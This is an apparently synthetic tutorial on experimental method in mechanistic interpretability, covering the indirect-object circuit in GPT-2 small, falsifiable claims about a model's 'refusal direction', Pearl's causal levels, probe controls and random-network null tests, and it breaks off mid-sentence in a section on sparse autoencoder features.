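# Observations and explanations in mechanistic interpretability: designing experiments that test a central claim

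## What researchers observe inside a model and what counts as explaining it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning that studies the internal computation of neural networks to explain their behaviour. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations governed by millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network performs well, and no engineer writes down how the network should solve any particular problem. Researchers therefore have to study the trained network to find out how it solves one.

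Researchers can record any number the network computes, delete a part and run the network again, or swap in values from a different input. An observation is what such a measurement or intervention showed on the inputs and model tested. An explanation is an account of which internal parts and steps cause a behaviour, and it predicts results that nobody has seen yet. Getting from an observation to an explanation takes further evidence, which researchers have often failed to gather. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, that the field has commonly mistaken hypotheses about a network's parts for conclusions.

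### A transformer and a test sentence

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. Researchers often study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, because it is small enough to analyse in detail. It has 12 layers, and each layer contains 12 attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

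Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers that encodes its identity and its position. Every head and every MLP reads the current list and adds its own output to it, so the list at each position is a running total of everything written there so far. Researchers call this total the residual stream. If x is the stream entering a layer and h₁ to h₁₂ are the layer's heads, then after the attention step the stream is

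x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

Each head contributes its own term to the sum, which is why a researcher can measure or remove the output of a single head.

Heads move information between positions. At the position where it writes, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one. The scores from these comparisons are converted into weights that add up to one, called the head's attention. The head then sums the values from those positions, weighted by attention, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP works on one position at a time, transforming the contents of the stream there and adding the result back. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. An activation is the set of numbers the network computes at one place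 while processing one input.

The running example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the sensible next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences like this in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small picks the right name, a task they call indirect object identification. Their main measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a general tendency to expect a name after "gave a drink to", cancels out. The average difference was 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which they generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On a single sentence, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56).

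Researchers still study the task, although the model is no longer as prominent. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) analyses the task in six models, including LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

### The basic tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations, such as whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. They choose the property in advance and label the training data for it.

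A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which requires no such choice, is a separate small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sparse sum of learned directions, called features. Only a few of the many features are active on any one input. People or other language models then label a feature from the text on which it is most active.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the Mary-and-John task that contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

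An intervention is a change to an input or an activation, made to see its effect. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the same activation from a run on another chosen input, such as a sentence with three unrelated names.

### Four observations, and what people are tempted to add

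Each row below pairs a result with a "because" statement that the result suggests but does not establish. The probe result is invented, and the other three come from Wang and colleagues.

| Kind of result | Observation | "Because" statement |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | GPT-2 small scores the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of sentences | It does so because it detects the repeated name and rules it out |
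| Readable property | A probe at the last token recovers whether the repeated name came first or second | The model answers "Mary" because later layers use that position |
| Activation pattern | Three heads in late layers place on average 0.59 of their attention on the right name | The model answers "Mary" because these heads copy the name to the output |
| Intervention effect | Ablating those three heads together lowers the logit difference by only 5% | The answer survives because the three heads do very little |

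A model that simply avoided the most recent name would also answer "Mary" to the running example. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small with an extra sentence in the middle of the prompt. When the extra sentence made both names occur twice ("Mary had a good day"), the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When it mentioned the already repeated name instead, errors fell to 0.4%. Repetition therefore affects the answer, and avoiding the latest name cannot fully explain the behaviour. Ruling out repeated names cannot fully explain it either, because that rule leaves no name to choose when both are repeated, and GPT-2 small still got about three quarters of those sentences right.

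Even a plain accuracy percentage should be reported with its scoring rule. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task. This lower figure would make sense if the right name had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not only the other name, since Wang and colleagues measured an average probability of 49% for the right name.

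A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. The same problem arises in neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Features raise similar questions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds features on the Mary-and-John task that expose a signal about position, and then has to consider whether the model would compute that signal for any text.

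An attention pattern shows where a head reads, but not what it writes. Of the four, it is the easiest to mistake for an explanation, because a head that attends to "Mary" just before the model outputs "Mary" appears to be copying the name. Wang and colleagues therefore tested for copying separately. They took the residual stream at a name's position, passed it through the matrices that determine a head's output, and counted how often that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The rate was above 95% for the three heads and below 20% for an average head, which is decent evidence of copying. They also found two other heads that attend in the same way but write in the opposite direction, lowering the correct name's score, a difference that the attention patterns alone don't show.

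After the ablation, Wang and colleagues found that other heads, which normally contribute less, had taken over producing the answer. The small drop could therefore mean that the ablated heads do little, or that they do a lot but have substitutes. Hu and colleagues make the general point that an intervention can show that a component is causally relevant without identifying what it computes. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly limit what an ablation supports to a claim about the effect of that edit on the prompts tested.

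### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply the philosophical literature on mechanisms in biology to neural networks. On their account, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts, describes what each one does, and shows how their arrangement produces the behaviour. Even an accurate description of a regularity is not a mechanistic explanation. Someone who knows the parts and their arrangement also knows where to intervene.

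The account that Wang and colleagues give of the running example has this form. In simplified form, it goes as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" (others to the word after it) and write down that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
2. At the last token, "to", a further group of heads reads this information from the second "John" and adds a signal to the stream.
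3. The signal enters the queries of the three late heads described above and lowers their attention to "John".
4. With "John" suppressed, the late heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The organisation matters here because the one-line summary "find the repeated name and output the other one" would be equally true of a model that passed along the name itself ("avoid John") and a model that passed along its location ("avoid the second name in the sentence"). Wang and colleagues tested for the two signals separately and found both, with location having the greater effect. A researcher can't use the one-line summary to predict what will happen when they patch in activations from a sentence with other names in the same places, because the two versions predict different results.

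Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a stricter definition with four conditions. The explanation must be:

- *Model-level.* It concerns the neural network itself. The software around the network, such as the procedure that picks words from its probabilities or the tools it can call, lies outside.
- *Ontic.* It refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a sequence of causes, and fails because there is no aether.
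- *Causal-mechanistic.* It goes step by step from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real atoms and skips the steps. An appeal to purpose fails too: that the heart exists to pump blood leaves out the chambers, valves and muscles that do the pumping.
- *Falsifiable.* Some possible result would count against it.

The third condition, that an explanation leave no gaps, is hard to meet. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads, although their early checks showed that GPT-2 small can no longer do the task when all MLPs after the first layer are removed. Their circuit explanation is one of the most detailed in the literature, but it is incomplete by this standard, as they readily acknowledge.

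Researchers also disagree about what an explanation should be measured against. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises well contains a single idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which a researcher's account can match more or less closely. Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. On this view, a division is good if it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand, much as biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. The two views overlap, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

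### Why access to the weights is not enough

A researcher with an open model knows every weight, can compute the exact output for any input, can repeat an experiment perfectly, and can set any activation to any value. This is more access than any biologist has ever had to an organism, and it is fair to ask what is left to explain.

A complete printout of the arithmetic behind "Mary" would arguably meet all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, because it concerns the model, refers to real quantities, has no gaps, and could be wrong. But it isn't compressed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat understanding as finding a shorter description from which a person can recover what was observed and predict what comes next. Someone with the printout would still have to run the model again to learn what it will do with a new sentence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also borrow a distinction from the vision scientist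 David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Researchers already have the implementation in the model's weights and are trying to find the algorithm.

Researchers can have full access to a model and still not recognize the algorithm it uses. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect, even though the model was tiny and fully open to inspection. An ordinary program for clock arithmetic would have produced the same outputs, but it would have been a wrong description of how the network computed them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore hold that an explanation's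 intermediate steps should match the model's activations layer by layer, in addition to its outputs matching.

The weights also come without a list of parts. The units that the architecture supplies are poor candidates, because single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers use SAEs to look for better units, but Hu and colleagues note that SAE features are not the only way to divide up the activations. A researcher therefore has to propose both the parts and their roles, and either proposal can be wrong. Some behaviours may not even have a description that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view, that people can understand whatever matters in such a network, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They offer it as a conjecture and give no argument for it.

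## Stating the central claim and its rivals before testing

A researcher who claims that part of a network plays a particular role needs to know what result would show the claim to be wrong. Many claims are too vague for that at first, and "This is the refusal direction" is typical. Developers train chat models to decline some requests, and researchers look inside the models for whatever controls this behavior. A direction is a list of numbers the same length as an activation. Researchers can read it by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a score for how strongly the activation points in that direction. They can also steer with it by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs.

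Someone who calls v "the refusal direction" may mean that the score is higher on requests the model declines, that steering with v makes the model decline more often, or that the model computes this score to determine whether to decline. No single experiment supports all three claims. A study's central claim is the one statement about the model that the researcher wants readers to believe, and a rival explanation is another account that predicts the same result. The researcher has to write both down precisely enough that they predict different results for some other experiment.

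### The demand for falsifiable hypotheses

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition and too rarely stated what outcomes would count for or against a hypothesis. One of its examples is saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that drove a network's decision. In a 2018 experiment it describes, many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after researchers reset all the network's weights. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. People found the maps convincing because edges stand out to them, and many studies had no baseline to show what a map would look like if the method failed to reflect the network.

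Leavitt and Morcos then took one hypothesis through four versions. The weakest, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", cannot be falsified, because nobody can say what a deep neural network (DNN) without that foundation would look like. The second predicts that neurons selective for some feature exist. This can be falsified, but a few such neurons would turn up by chance, and they might do nothing. The third predicts that ablating such neurons lowers test accuracy. The strongest predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons, in which case removing such a pattern should do more harm than removing single neurons.

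Leavitt and Morcos add that these two ablations separate what is necessary from what is sufficient. That claim seems too strong, since they write earlier in the same paper that ablating single neurons cannot test sufficiency. The competing predictions are the more useful part of the example, and they also apply to refusal.

### From a label to a testable claim

Here is an invented version of the refusal claim with everything named that a result would need in order to refute it:

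- *Component.* The direction v in layer 14, at the last token of the request.
- *Behaviour.* The model declines to do what the request asks.
- *Input distribution.* Harmless requests on ten everyday subjects, all of which the model normally answers. The test uses 500 of them.
- *Intervention.* Adding v to the activation at one fixed strength.
- *Metric.* The share of requests the model declines, as judged by people who do not know which edit it received.
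- *Result that would count against the claim.* Adding v raises this share by less than 30 percentage points more than adding a random direction of the same length does.

Each entry rules out a way to misread the result or explain it away. If the researcher doesn't define the behaviour, a script that searches for "I can't" will count "I can't wait to help you plan this trip" as a refusal. If the researcher doesn't specify the input distribution, they can dismiss a failure on medical questions by saying that those questions are special. The 30-point threshold is a judgement, and another researcher might reasonably choose 20, but without any threshold a rise of two points would pass as success.

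The resulting claim is much narrower than "this is the refusal direction". It covers one model, one layer, one edit and one kind of request, and it leaves open what v stands for.

### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels by the evidence needed to answer them. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to interpretability, using refusal as their worked example. Let h be the activation at a chosen layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

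The lowest level is association. The question is whether knowing h helps to predict refusal:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

Suppose a model refuses 50% of a mixed set of requests, but 95% of those that score high on v. The researcher can then say that refusal is decodable from this layer. According to Joshi and colleagues, the result does not support the claim that the model represents refusal there, or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might detect something else, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both the activation and the refusal.

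At the level of intervention, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value h̃, whatever the prompt would have produced, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Pearl writes such an act as "do":

p(y | do(h := h̃)) compared with p(y)

The two formulas can give very different numbers for the same network. If the earlier layer raises the score through one route and causes the refusal through another, the network refuses 95% of the time when the score is high. But when the researcher sets the score high by hand, the refusal rate stays at 50%, because nothing later in the network uses the score.

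If the rate does change, the researcher can say that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues hold that this is not evidence of *the* refusal mechanism. Other components might produce the same change, and even if an edit is enough to cause refusals, the model's ordinary refusals may not depend on what was edited. The result also doesn't show that the effect will hold on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would normally decline. They describe a steering direction as a control handle, meaning that it changes the behaviour but may mix several concepts and may not be the only direction that works.

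The highest level is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case that has already happened. Suppose a model complied with a harmful prompt x₀. Would it have refused that same prompt if its activation had been h̃? The quantity is the output in that one case:

y with h ← h̃, for the prompt x₀

A good answer supports a claim about this one run of the model. Extending that claim to other prompts also requires an account of how the relevant variables depend on one another.

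Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps, which Joshi and colleagues illustrate with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", completed by "Paris":

1. *Abduction.* Work out from the observed run what else, besides the activation in question, led to this output.
2. *Action.* Replace the layer-5 activation with the one from "The Colosseum is in".
3. *Prediction.* Run the rest of the computation with everything from the first step held fixed, and see whether the output becomes "Rome".

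They argue that ordinary activation patching carries out only the action, so most counterfactual statements in the field are really reports of interventions.

A doctor can't go back and treat the same person differently on the same day, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else equal. For claims about raw activations in a network that runs without randomness, the new output seems to be the counterfactual the researcher wanted, and Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. This reasoning is weaker for claims about concepts. To test "if the model had classed this request as harmful, it would have refused", even a researcher with access to the weights still has to work out which activations would have been different in that case and which would have stayed the same.

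Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. To estimate how often published claims go beyond their evidence in this way, Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases the wording belonged to a higher level than the method, or 47% after they excluded gaps that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These figures are uncertain, because the share ranged from 34% to 66% across seven language models that repeated the sorting with a fixed prompt. The figures also depend heavily on how verbs such as "encodes" are classified. Joshi and colleagues place these verbs at the counterfactual level in their coding rules but treat them as claims of association in their checklist for authors.

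### Estimand, intervention class and identification assumption

Three terms from causal inference help to keep a claim and its evidence at the same level.

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the research question if it could be computed. For the invented refusal claim it is

τ = E[R(x, h + αv)] − E[R(x, h + αu)]

where x is a request from the named distribution, α is the steering strength, u is a random direction of the same length as v, and R is 1 if the model declines and 0 if it does not. E stands for the average over all such requests and, in the second term, over random directions too. Nobody can run every possible harmless request, so the researcher estimates τ from a sample. If the model declines 190 of 500 requests with v and on average 15 of 500 with random directions, the estimate is 38% − 3%, or 35 points, and the claim survives. A probe study has a different estimand,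 namely how accurately a classifier can predict refusal from h. A researcher who measures a probe's accuracy and concludes that v controls refusal has estimated one quantity and reported another.

The intervention class is the set of manipulations that the claim covers. Joshi and colleagues sort these by what the researcher changes: the input text, an activation, a learned feature, or the weights. If one team studies "the refusal mechanism" by rewriting prompts and another by adding v in layer 14, their results can disagree without either being wrong, because they measured the effects of different interventions.

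An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a measured effect to support the causal claim drawn from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists such assumptions for the main methods. Lin and Liu looked for sections stating these assumptions in published papers and found none. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification," means that a good score shows that the intervention changed something, but not why the change points to the proposed mechanism rather than another. The table restates their examples in plainer terms.

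| Method | What researchers usually measure | Assumption that the measurement leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | The patch acts only through the proposed route, and the circuit includes every route that matters |
| Steering with an SAE feature | Change in behaviour | The SAE has found the model's own units, and the feature does not split into smaller ones |
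| Matching parts of the network to the variables of a simpler causal model | How often swapping activations gives the output that the simpler model predicts | The match reflects the network's structure and is not a product of the search for a match |
| Probing followed by ablation | Drop in the behaviour | The concept sits in one small place, and the ablation removes all of it |

A null result depends on these assumptions too. Lin and Liu point out that a concept spread across many components can remain after an ablation, much as the model still answered "Mary" after losing three heads.

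Stronger claims require more assumptions. Lin and Liu list "circuit completeness", the condition that the targeted components account for all the causal pathways, as an assumption of activation patching in general. But a researcher who claims only that adding v raises refusals does not need it, because the effect is real whether or not other routes exist. It is needed for the claim that the model refuses by this route alone. Even for the weaker claim, the researcher must assume, for example, that the judges can tell a refusal from a confused answer. To claim that refusals rise because v carries the decision to refuse, the researcher must also assume that the edit works through whatever v normally carries, and not by disrupting the network.

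### Rivals that predict the same result

Researchers often find a direction by comparing activations on two sets of requests. Suppose the harmful requests in one set also tend to mention weapons and sound hostile, while the harmless requests in the other are polite and deal with everyday subjects. A direction that separates the two sets could track any of these differences. Joshi and colleagues point out that if honest texts in a dataset are always formal, a feature that fits the label "honest" fits the label "formal" equally well. They conclude that a label describes a feature together with the examples used to find it, not the feature alone.

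A serious rival also has to explain the steering result. The hypothesis that v tracks tone explains it only if the model also tends to decline hostile requests, so that adding "hostility" to a polite request produces a refusal.

The table below is invented. Its first row is the central claim in its ambitious form, that v carries the decision to refuse, and the other rows are rival explanations. In one of the experiments, the prompt tells the model to discuss only cooking. The model then declines a question about train times, even though the question is harmless, polite and on an everyday subject.

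| Explanation | Read v on the original two sets | Add v to harmless requests | Add a random direction of the same length | Read v on harmless questions declined under the cooking rule | Read v on polite, harmless questions about weapons that the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusal:* v carries the decision to decline | Scores differ | Refusals rise | No rise | High | Low |
| *Harmfulness:* v marks a request as harmful, and later layers decline harmful requests | Scores differ | Refusals rise | No rise | Low | Low |
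| *Topic:* v marks a sensitive subject, and the model often declines those | Scores differ | Refusals rise | No rise | Low | High |
| *Tone:* v marks hostile wording, and the model often declines hostile requests | Scores differ | Refusals rise | No rise | Low | Low |
| *Damage:* any edit of this size upsets the model, which falls back on declining | Scores differ | Refusals rise | Refusals rise | No prediction | No prediction |

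All five explanations fit the readings of v on the original sets, as expected, because the researcher chose v to separate those sets. They also all fit the result of adding v to harmless requests, which is easier to overlook because steering is an intervention and its effect may be large. A study with only these two tests could report an accurate probe and a strong causal effect, but these results would give no reason to prefer "refusal" to "hostile tone" as the name for v.

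The testable claim written out earlier already includes a comparison with a random direction, which tests whether damage explains the result. The 35-point result would therefore count against damage, but it would not help us choose among harmfulness, topic and tone.

The cooking rule is the most informative test, because the model declines a request that is not harmful, sensitive or rude. A high score there would contradict all three rivals. But v could be responding to the unusual instruction in the prompt, so the researcher should also measure v on cooking questions, which the model answers under the same rule. If v represents the decision to decline, the score should be high for the train question and low for a question about soup.

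Real scores usually fall between the values that two explanations predict, and it is much easier to decide what such a score would mean before seeing it. Suppose v averages 8 on the harmful requests that the model declines and 1 on the harmless ones that it answers. For the train question, the refusal explanation predicts about 8 and the harmfulness explanation predicts about 1. An average of 4 would suggest that v mixes refusal and harmfulness, which is a sixth explanation and should have its own row.

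Filling in the table before running any experiments also shows where the planned tests are too weak. Harmfulness and tone have the same entry in every column, so if the cooking-rule score came out low, the tests would not distinguish them. Adding rude but harmless questions on everyday subjects would separate the two, since these should score high if tone explains the score and low if harmfulness does.

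A high score on the cooking-rule test shows only that v is associated with declining across a wider range of cases. The steering experiment, with its random comparison, shows that v can cause declining. Together, these results are decent evidence that v carries something close to the decision to refuse. They don't show that every refusal depends on v or that no other direction would do as well, and several explanations may remain even after careful tests.

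### Where causal interpretations still fall short

Interventions have become routine since 2020, and in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) think this has partly met Leavitt and Morcos's demand for falsifiable hypotheses. They rate the hypotheses in causal and mechanistic work as weakly to moderately falsifiable. They want hypotheses that are more falsifiable because they hope to use interpretability to find and repair faults in models, and a repair based on a wrong explanation may fail when the inputs change.

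Lee and colleagues see three common faults in proposed features. Many are non-specific, so intervening on one changes several behaviours and its role stays unclear. Many are inconsistent, because the same edit shifts behaviour on one input but not on a similar one. Many are underdetermined, because several different features influence the same behaviour and researchers have no principled way to identify the true cause. For a claim to be properly falsifiable, Lee and colleagues ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success and failure.

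In one of their examples, researchers identified a refusal feature by training an SAE on a model's activations for chat-formatted text, but the feature did not carry over when the same model received ordinary web text. A claim about such a feature should therefore specify the SAE's training data as part of the component's definition. Otherwise, two people can use the same label for different things without realizing it.

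Their example of underdetermination is a thought experiment about translation. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and uses the masculine "el" for the doctor. A researcher finds a neuron whose activity causes that output. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron might then respond to the profession, which would make the model biased, or to the person's gender, which would not. Both explanations make the same predictions on any input resembling the training data, so further interventions on those inputs cannot distinguish them. The researcher needs sentences for which the two explanations predict different activity, such as one about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is a baker.

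Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictive power: SAEs, probes, attention patterns, and concept bottleneck models, which developers train to make decisions through a set of concepts labelled by experts. None gets the top rating on all three. The ratings are brief judgements, and it is odd to rate a method on falsifiability, since the same probe can be used to test a vague claim or a precise one. The readings in the refusal table need only a simple linear score, and they could still refute a claim about v.

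Their charge of inconsistency also confuses a false claim with one whose scope was never stated. If a researcher predicts that an edit will raise refusals on every everyday subject and it fails on half of them, the claim was falsifiable and turned out to be false. The failure goes unnoticed only when the researcher never said which subjects the claim covered and keeps the label "refusal direction" because the edit worked on the other half.

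## Checking what probes and learned features show

An accurate probe or a convincingly labelled feature shows that activations correlate with something a person recognises. This is evidence of association, the lowest of the three levels in Pearl's causal hierarchy. The probe may have learned to compute the property itself, or the property may be so obvious in the input text that any network's activations would carry it. A researcher can check for both possibilities before running an intervention.

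### How much a probe learns by itself

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict a word's part of speech from the language model's activation for that word. If the activation identifies the word, a powerful probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun. Its accuracy is then weak evidence that the model has computed anything about grammar.

The classic check comes from the early literature on probing, which dealt with models that are tiny by current standards. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang kept the activations and the type of probe but replaced the real labels with nonsense. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one label at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as a preposition. Nothing in the model's training could have prepared it for these labels, so a probe can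 only predict them by memorising them. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The numbers below are invented.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| Small neural network | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The small network is more accurate, but it does nearly as well on nonsense labels, so its 95% is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. The linear probe's 92% is better evidence. Hewitt and Liang found a real conflict between accuracy and selectivity in ELMo, a 2018 language model. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but probes on its second layer were much more selective, so it was unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

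The random-label control works only when the test sentences reuse words from the training sentences, because no rule connects a new word to its random label. It is also best suited to properties that depend mostly on the word itself. A property such as "this name is a repeat" depends on the earlier text, so a random label for each word would not be a fair comparison, and the researcher would have to design another control.

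In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because the aim is to estimate how much information the activations contain. The same year, Voita and Titov instead measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a long memorised list takes more bits than a simple rule. This measure is better than accuracy for many purposes, but like selectivity, it reflects how easily a researcher can read the property from the activations. The rest of the network may not use the property at all.

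Even a good probe may not give the direction that the model uses. The forum post *stefanhex s shortform* explains why a probe trained by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier, can point somewhere else. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the model represents truth as t × (1, 0) and an unrelated property as s × (1, 1), so the activation is their sum, (t + s, s). The best way to read t is to subtract the second number from the first, which gives a probe direction of (1, −1), while the model's direction for truth is (1, 0). Steering with the probe would change both properties, because adding (1, −1) to the activation raises t by 2 and lowers s by 1. The difference between the average activations of true and false statements does give (1, 0) here, as long as t and s are uncorrelated.

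### Properties that are encoded but unused

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether models encode information that their task doesn't require. They trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using data arranged so that a property such as verb tense could not help. Probes still detected the property. Much of this was due to the pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each word, which already carried the information before the models were trained on the task. In further tests on synthetic data, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

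This work is old and used small models, but its logic applies to any network that passes its input forward. In a transformer's residual stream, information from the first layer often survives to the last unless something overwrites it. A probe for refusal at layer 14 could therefore succeed because of a word that the embedding layer wrote into the stream. Later researchers addressed this by removing the property and observing the model's behaviour, but running the same probe on an untrained network is a control that takes less work.

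### Comparing a trained network with random ones

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance.

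Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result in a neural network. They gave random weights to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They then fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance on sentences left out of its training data.

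The random network differs from the salmon in that it receives every word of the review, whereas the fish had no information about the photographs. Random weights turn "wonderful" and "terrible" into different numbers, and averaging the numbers for all the words gives something like a scrambled word count. Some of the components may correlate with sentiment only by chance, but the probe's success is probably real. It shows that the review contains clues to its sentiment, but gives no reason to think that training taught the network anything about sentiment.

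A randomised-network test is a null control that puts a number on this. The version that Méloux and colleagues give has four steps:

1. Choose a score for the finding, such as the probe's accuracy on new sentences, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Create B null networks that keep the architecture but destroy what the network learned. The usual way is to draw all the weights again at random, though a researcher can also rotate the activations at random or shuffle the labels.
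3. Run the whole method again on each null network, including the training of a new probe, and compute the same score.
4. Count how many null networks score at least as high as the trained one, and compute

p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that an untrained network would rarely do as well. Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network has to beat all 20 to get below the customary 0.05, since a single tie gives 2/21, or about 0.095. Twenty networks are too few for a study that tests every layer. The simplest correction for testing BERT's 12 layers is to divide 0.05 by 12, which would require at least 239 random networks.

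For sentiment, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on every layer using 1,000 sentences. All layers of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend. When they repeated the test for parts of speech with 500 sentences, the middle layers did differ significantly from the random networks, though their advantage was much smaller than it was over random guessing. So the test can reject some findings and keep others.

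BERT may still represent sentiment despite the negative result. The test used a linear probe on averaged activations from a modest number of sentences, so it could have missed a real difference.

The choice of null network also matters. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues looked for the latitude and longitude of places in the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, to test what those layers add to the embeddings. The trained model's final layers did clearly better. The size of the gain is hard to judge because the paper describes the change in the share of variance explained, from about 0.12 to about 0.38, as a fall, although it is a rise.

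Méloux and colleagues rightly call the test a very low bar. A trained network can pass it because training made a property easier to decode, even if nothing later in the network uses that property.

### Learned features in random transformers

The input text can mislead researchers in the same way when they use SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

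- the trained model;
- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

Another language model, with 70 billion parameters, labelled 100 features from each SAE. To score a label, the researchers marked words in sample texts, sometimes where the feature was active and sometimes where it was not. They then asked the language model to identify the correctly marked texts from the label. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

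In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained model. The noise control stayed near chance, so the score does distinguish both from noise. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Measures of how well the SAE reproduces the activations were also similar for trained and random models.

In one completely random model, a feature was active on the token "Stark", as in Starkville, "Stark Raving" and Tony Stark. A language model labelled the feature "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Anyone who read only the label would think the network had a concept of authority.

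Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

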